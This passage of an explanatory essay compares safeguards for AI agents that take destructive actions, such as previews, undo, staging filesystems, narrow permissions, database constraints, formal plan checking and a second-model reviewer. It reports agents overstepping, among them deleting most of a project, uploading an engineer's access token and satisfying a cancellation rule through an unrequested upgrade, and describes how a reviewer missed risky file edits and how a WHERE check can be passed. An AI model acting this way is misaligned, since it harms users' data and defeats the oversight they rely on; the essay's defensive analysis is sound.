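Later steps may also depend on earlier ones. The assistant can't list the people it will email until it has merged the duplicates and the owner has decided whom to delete. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming once at the end, when an early mistake might force them to start again. The experiment measured preference rather than how many errors people caught, but it suggests a reasonable compromise. The owner could approve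 the export and the merge together, since neither destroys anything if the shop keeps the original accounts. The assistant would then show the final lists of customers and recipients and ask again just before the deletion and the email.

The owner also needs to be able to say what a refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on another way. An owner who rejects the deletion might mean "not these customers" or "don't delete anyone", and the screen should offer both options.

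### A question before the plan

The assistant can also ask what the user means before it makes a plan. Li and colleagues tested this by telling a model to ask a fixed number of questions before it wrote its query. The model got 64.9% of the tasks right with two questions and 88.9% with ten.

The later questions were less useful. When the model asked about ten questions per task, roughly half dealt with ambiguities listed in the benchmark, 2.9 were about things that didn't matter, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

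Between two questions and ten, each extra question raised accuracy by an average of three percentage points. If a wrong result would waste 2,000 minutes, each extra question saves an average of an hour, so even a fairly uninformative one is worth asking. If a wrong result would waste five minutes, the question saves only nine seconds. These figures overstate the benefit of long interviews, however, because the simulated user never got tired or annoyed. A real owner facing a tenth question might pick any answer to end the questioning. And since 11% of the results were still wrong after ten questions, a permanent action would still need a preview.

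When the model can list the possible meanings of a request, it's usually better to let the owner choose between them in the preview than to ask first, because an owner who has to pick a date in advance can't see how many customers each date would affect.

A separate question makes more sense than a preview when the model has no good first guess, or when the missing fact isn't in the database. If the owner types "delete Brown's account" and the shop has six customers called Brown, a preview for one of them would probably be wrong, while asking "Which Brown?" takes a few seconds.

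For such cases, Horvitz also recommended doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the shop's owner asked for a "clean-up" of the customer list, the assistant could sort the customers by the date of their last order and let the owner choose the cutoff.

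## Can undo, narrow permissions or automatic checks replace the inspection?

Previews take time, and people overlook mistakes in them. The shop's owner could skip the preview if deleted customer records were easy to restore, if the assistant had no permission to delete them, or if software caught wrong deletions automatically.

### Undo

Interface designers were arguing against confirmation boxes long before language models could delete anything. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, writes that these boxes appear so often that people click through them automatically, even when the warning matters. Aza Raskin's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in *A List Apart*, explains why a more noticeable warning doesn't help. Clicking "delete" and then "OK" soon becomes one habit. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it, but Raskin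 thinks this only makes people concentrate on the typing. Gmail moves a deleted message to the trash at once and offers an "Undo" link, so a user who meant to delete it has nothing more to do.

Anthropic's coding study, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, suggests that Raskin and Platt are at least partly right. But they mostly discuss slips, such as deleting the wrong email, where the person knows which one they meant to delete. A reader commenting on Raskin's article defends undo by saying that people who destroy their work by mistake almost always realize it within a second or two. The shop's owner wouldn't realize the mistake that quickly, because "I've removed 1,900 inactive customers" sounds like exactly what the owner asked for. Unlike an "Are you sure?" prompt, a preview also shows the owner a cutoff date and a number of orders they haven't seen before.

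*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the case for undo to language models. It argues that the system should act first and let the user check afterwards, because people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. This approach, which the paper calls post-facto validation, depends on an undo function and, for actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, on limits on the damage the model can do.

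GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. One is to leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result. This is reliable, but it would freeze the shop's checkout while the owner was at lunch. The other is to have the model write a second command that reverses the first, using the original command and the database's structure. This can work for an insertion, because deleting the new row reverses it. Reversing the shop's deletion would require the details of 1,900 customers and 8,400 orders, which appear in neither the command nor the structure, so the software would have to copy them before deleting anything.

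For other online services, GoEX lets the model propose a reverse action and records whether it worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" about each. A single failed reversal can still mean a permanent loss if the action destroyed the only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can instead supply a list of tested pairs of actions and reversals. Patil and colleagues concede that checking afterwards isn't always best. They would judge a cake by tasting it rather than checking its recipe, but for an audit report they might prefer to check the process. They suggest that services offer dry runs, so that users can approve a change before it becomes final.

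Gyawali and colleagues want users to be able to undo a command long after it ran. In NaSh, their proposed shell, each command would change the real files immediately, and the system would save the old version of every file the command touched. Users could later undo one command's changes, or restore a single file, as long as the disk had room. NaSh would ask the user before making calls to outside services, which it can't easily undo.

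### What undo depends on

The owner has to notice the mistake before the undo expires. Suppose the shop keeps deleted records for 30 days. A deletion on 6 December becomes permanent in early January, and the owner may not look for the missing orders until the tax return is due in spring.

The shop's earlier figures show how reliably the owner would have to notice. With 5% of plans wrong, a preview paid for itself when a mistake would cost more than 65 minutes. Suppose that undoing a deletion takes ten minutes, while rebuilding the orders after the deadline still takes 2,000. If the owner notices 90% of wrong deletions in time, each one costs an average of

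0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 209 minutes,

so the preview is still worth showing. To make it unnecessary, the owner would have to notice more than 97% of wrong deletions in time.

Some systems undo actions without waiting for a person to notice a problem. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, has an agent that keeps a stack of completed actions and reverts them depending on a severity score. These methods suit crashes and broken services, but a deletion that uses the wrong date still runs successfully, so nothing would trigger the undo.

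Undoing an agent's action can also erase or conflict with changes other people have made since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file that somebody else had since changed. Restoring the whole original file always erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved it when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added since. Similarly, the shop would lose today's orders if it restored last night's backup. Even restoring only the deleted customers could cause conflicts, for example if one of them had already opened a new account with the same email address.

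Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Restoring the shop's own records would not meet the last condition if the deletion had already prompted a mailing company to drop 1,900 addresses. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds that the ability to undo payments, deletions and other external effects is even rarer.

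### Staging: inspecting the work afterwards

*Staging* avoids some of these problems by holding changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, built a staging filesystem called YoloFS that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged, records the change in its own storage, and shows the agent a version of the disk with the change applied. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of files added, changed, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes. YoloFS rejects commits from the agent.

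YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS also controls access to files. A rule for a file or folder can allow access, forbid it, permit reading only, or require the user's approval, either for every access or only for writes. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the file and the operation. It denies access if nobody answers in time. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, which the agent can't avoid by using a different command.

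To test self-correction, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. After the formatter ran, Claude Code saw the deleted files in the list of changes, returned to the previous snapshot, and only then read the script and recognized it as destructive.

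In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal for a deployment. The damage stayed in the staging layer, where a user could still reject it. But the experiment didn't measure how often users would have rejected such changes, because no person reviewed them.

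An agent may not notice that it has misread a request. It can tell that a formatter shouldn't delete documentation, but deleting 2,050 customers looks like a reasonable response to a request to remove inactive ones. Even with the list of deleted rows, the agent couldn't tell which date the owner had in mind.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. In 112 routine tasks of one file operation each, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Interactions per task fell from an average of 0.9 to 0.4. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS required no approval because it could reverse any change. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, by running commands in a restricted environment first.

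These counts include only the requests that held up the agent, not the final review, where the user decides what to keep. With staging, the user still has to inspect the changes, but does so after the work. That is often better, because the user can see what a script did and make one decision instead of forty. It can also mean reviewing hundreds of changes at once, after the agent has built later work on an early mistake. And because YoloFS stages only files, it can't hold back a payment or a change to a database on another company's server.

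### Narrow permissions

Every safeguard so far lets the model attempt the deletion. A simpler approach is to make the deletion impossible by limiting the model's access. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. GoEX applies a basic version by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. If the user asks to send a message on Slack, GoEX releases the Slack credentials but not the bank's.

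Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. If the shop's assistant connects to the database through a read-only role, it can't delete a customer, even if it misreads a request or an attacker hides instructions in a web page. The agent at PocketOS found a token with far broader permissions than its task required, and separate credentials for the live database would have stopped it. Narrow permissions also work well with previews, because the shop's model only fills in a record and a read-only role is enough for that.

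The shop could go further and use *soft deletion*, which marks a row as deleted without removing it. Several readers of Raskin's article recommend this as an easy way to offer undo. On PostgreSQL, the developer could give an assistant permission to read the tables and change one column:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO assistant;
GRANT UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers TO assistant;
```

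The shop's software would hide any customer with a date in that column, and the orders would remain. This removes most of the danger, and for many shops it would be the best single change. But it can't replace every real deletion, because a customer may ask the shop to erase their personal data.

Soft deletion also doesn't stop the assistant from hiding the wrong people. If it counted from 1 January, it would hide 150 customers who bought something last December, and they would miss this year's Christmas mailing. The owner could restore their accounts in January but couldn't recover the lost sales.

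The permission can't prevent this because both cutoff dates lead to the same kind of change in the same column. A limit of 2,000 customers per request would stop the January version, which hides 2,050, and allow the other, which hides 1,900. But the limit would catch the mistake only by luck, and it would also block the right change for an owner who did mean "since 1 January".

Tight permissions can also backfire when they interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user needed to allow only the duplicate deletions, but the setting could only block all deletions or allow them all.

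### Rules in the database

Automatic checks can be more selective than permissions because they can test the details of a change. Databases already enforce some rules, called constraints, such as the shop's foreign key between orders and customers. These constraints apply to every program that writes to the database, including code a model writes for a single task.

In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested what happens when a database doesn't enforce the rules its data should follow. They chose six unenforced rules in a database of students, instructors and content, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to each write the SQL for six fully specified changes, five times per change. In all 60 trials, the models wrote a plain INSERT or UPDATE with no check.

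Listing the rules in the prompt helped, but the results were uneven:

| What the model wrote | Trials |
|---|---|
| A condition that makes the command change nothing if it would break a rule | 40 |
| A check that raises an error if the change would break a rule | 15 |
| No check | 4 |
| An empty response | 1 |

With the most common solution, if the condition blocks the change, the database reports zero changed rows but no error, so a program that doesn't check the row count could still tell the user that the change had worked. Many of the checks that did raise an error could fail when two programs wrote at the same moment. The SQL also became much longer, growing for one rule from an average of 16 words to 153, which gives reviewers more to read. Kalumin and Deshpande identified these weaknesses by inspecting the SQL, not by recording failures. They conclude that the database should enforce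 such rules itself, and their results support that.

The right constraint would also protect the shop's orders. If the developer replaced the cascade with a rule that blocks the deletion of any customer who has orders, the assistant could delete only 700 of the 2,600 customers who haven't ordered in the last 365 days, the ones who never bought anything. The owner would have to find another way to shorten the list.

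But a constraint defines which data is valid, and the shop's database would be valid after any of the four deletions. It can hold 8,100 customers or 7,950 without violating a constraint.

### Checking the whole plan against rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's entire plan before the agent makes any tool call. A model first translates a company's written policies into logical rules, which people review and correct. For each request, the agent writes a plan that sets out every step and branch in a small formal language. A verification program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. For example, if an airline's policy forbids cancelling a booking until the agent has checked whether the passenger has already flown, SOTERIA rejects any plan that skips the check and reports what went wrong to the agent, which can try up to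 eight more times. A monitor then checks each call as it happens, in case the agent departs from the plan or part of the plan remains unproved.

Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria allowed no rule violations. In one test, the best alternative kept 93% of tasks free of violations. Soteria often improved the agents' work as well. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks with Soteria and 56% with the best alternative.

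This study measures whether an agent obeyed the rules separately from whether it did what the user wanted, and the two results can differ widely. On a set of difficult tasks involving files, documents and other tools, Opus followed every rule under Soteria but completed only 19%. An agent can also satisfy a rule in a way the rule's author never intended. In one run without Soteria, an agent upgraded a passenger to business class to make a booking eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it.

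Soteria's database rules require every `DELETE` to include a `WHERE` and forbid commands that drop or empty a table. The first rule would stop the common accident of deleting every row by leaving out the condition, but it checks only that the word `WHERE` appears, so `DELETE FROM customers WHERE TRUE` would pass and delete every customer record.

Suppose the shop's owner meant the last 365 days. The right command and the wrong one get the same results:

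| Check | Last order before 6 December 2025 | Last order before 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The SQL is valid | Pass | Pass |
| The program's role may delete customers | Pass | Pass |
| Every remaining order has a customer | Pass | Pass |
| The DELETE includes a WHERE | Pass | Pass |
| The command doesn't drop or empty a table | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant listed the tables first | Pass | Pass |
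| **Customers deleted** | **1,900** | **2,050** |

Adding more rules of this kind wouldn't help, because the right command depends on what the owner meant, not on the data. A rule that "the last year" always means 365 days would make the assistant predictable, but an owner who didn't know the rule could still delete the wrong customer records.

### Asking a second model

A model can review an action more flexibly than a fixed rule can. It doesn't become less careful after fifty prompts, and it can read a long script in seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as deleting many files, before it runs. Anthropic says that in its tests this check caught more dangerous commands than people did, and in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several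 plans.

gu-log (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's earlier tests, reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A quicker first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of those cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

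The reviewer did much worse when the user's permission was unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations involving servers and software releases. The reviewer failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because agents could make risky changes by editing files, and those edits never reached the reviewer. Because the situations were deliberately hard, the 81% figure is a poor estimate of the failure rate in everyday use, but unclear permission is also the difficulty in the shop.

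A reviewing model can help with a misreading if it has relevant information that the first model lacked. With the same evidence, it faces the same minimum error rate. Agreement between the two models adds no new information from the owner, though it may look like confirmation.

Sometimes the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, such as an instruction the agent lost when the software shortened a long session, or a company policy the agent never saw. The reviewer can also catch simple mistakes, such as the agent writing 2024 instead of 2025 in a cutoff date.

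A reviewer can more easily catch actions that nobody requested, because it can compare them with the user's instructions and see that nothing there called for them. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. The shop owner did ask for a deletion, so a reviewer making the same comparison would find nothing wrong.

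A second model might also detect an interpretation that the first missed. It still can't determine which of the two dates the owner meant, but it can trigger a question to the owner. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to try another approach. That doesn't help with an ambiguous deletion, because only the owner can supply the missing date.

### Combining the safeguards

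The right combination depends largely on whether the user can reverse the action, and that isn't always obvious. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale, from those that change nothing to those with effects, such as disclosure, that nobody can take back. Of the 203 tools that change something, they placed 115 in the most serious class. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were more serious. The disagreements were often about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the change. A developer who isn't sure whether an action can be reversed should therefore treat it as permanent until someone has tested the recovery.

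| Kind of action | Safeguards that work without the user | What the user inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary business data | Read-only role | Nothing beforehand |
| Reading passwords or private files | Access blocked by default | The file and the reason, before the agent opens it |
| Editing files in a project | Staging, snapshots, and an agent that checks its own changes | The combined changes, before committing them |
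| Correcting a single record | Constraints and a saved copy of the old value | A short report with an undo button |
| Hiding or changing many records | Soft deletion, constraints, and permission to change only the necessary columns | A preview with the numbers and the other readings |
| Permanently deleting records | Separate credentials, a tested backup, and a constraint that protects linked records | The full preview, before anything runs |
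| Sending emails or payments | Limits on recipients and amounts, and a short delay before sending | The exact message, recipients and amount, before sending |
| Erasing a live database or its backups | No permission for the assistant, and a rule that blocks the command | Nothing, because the assistant can't do it |
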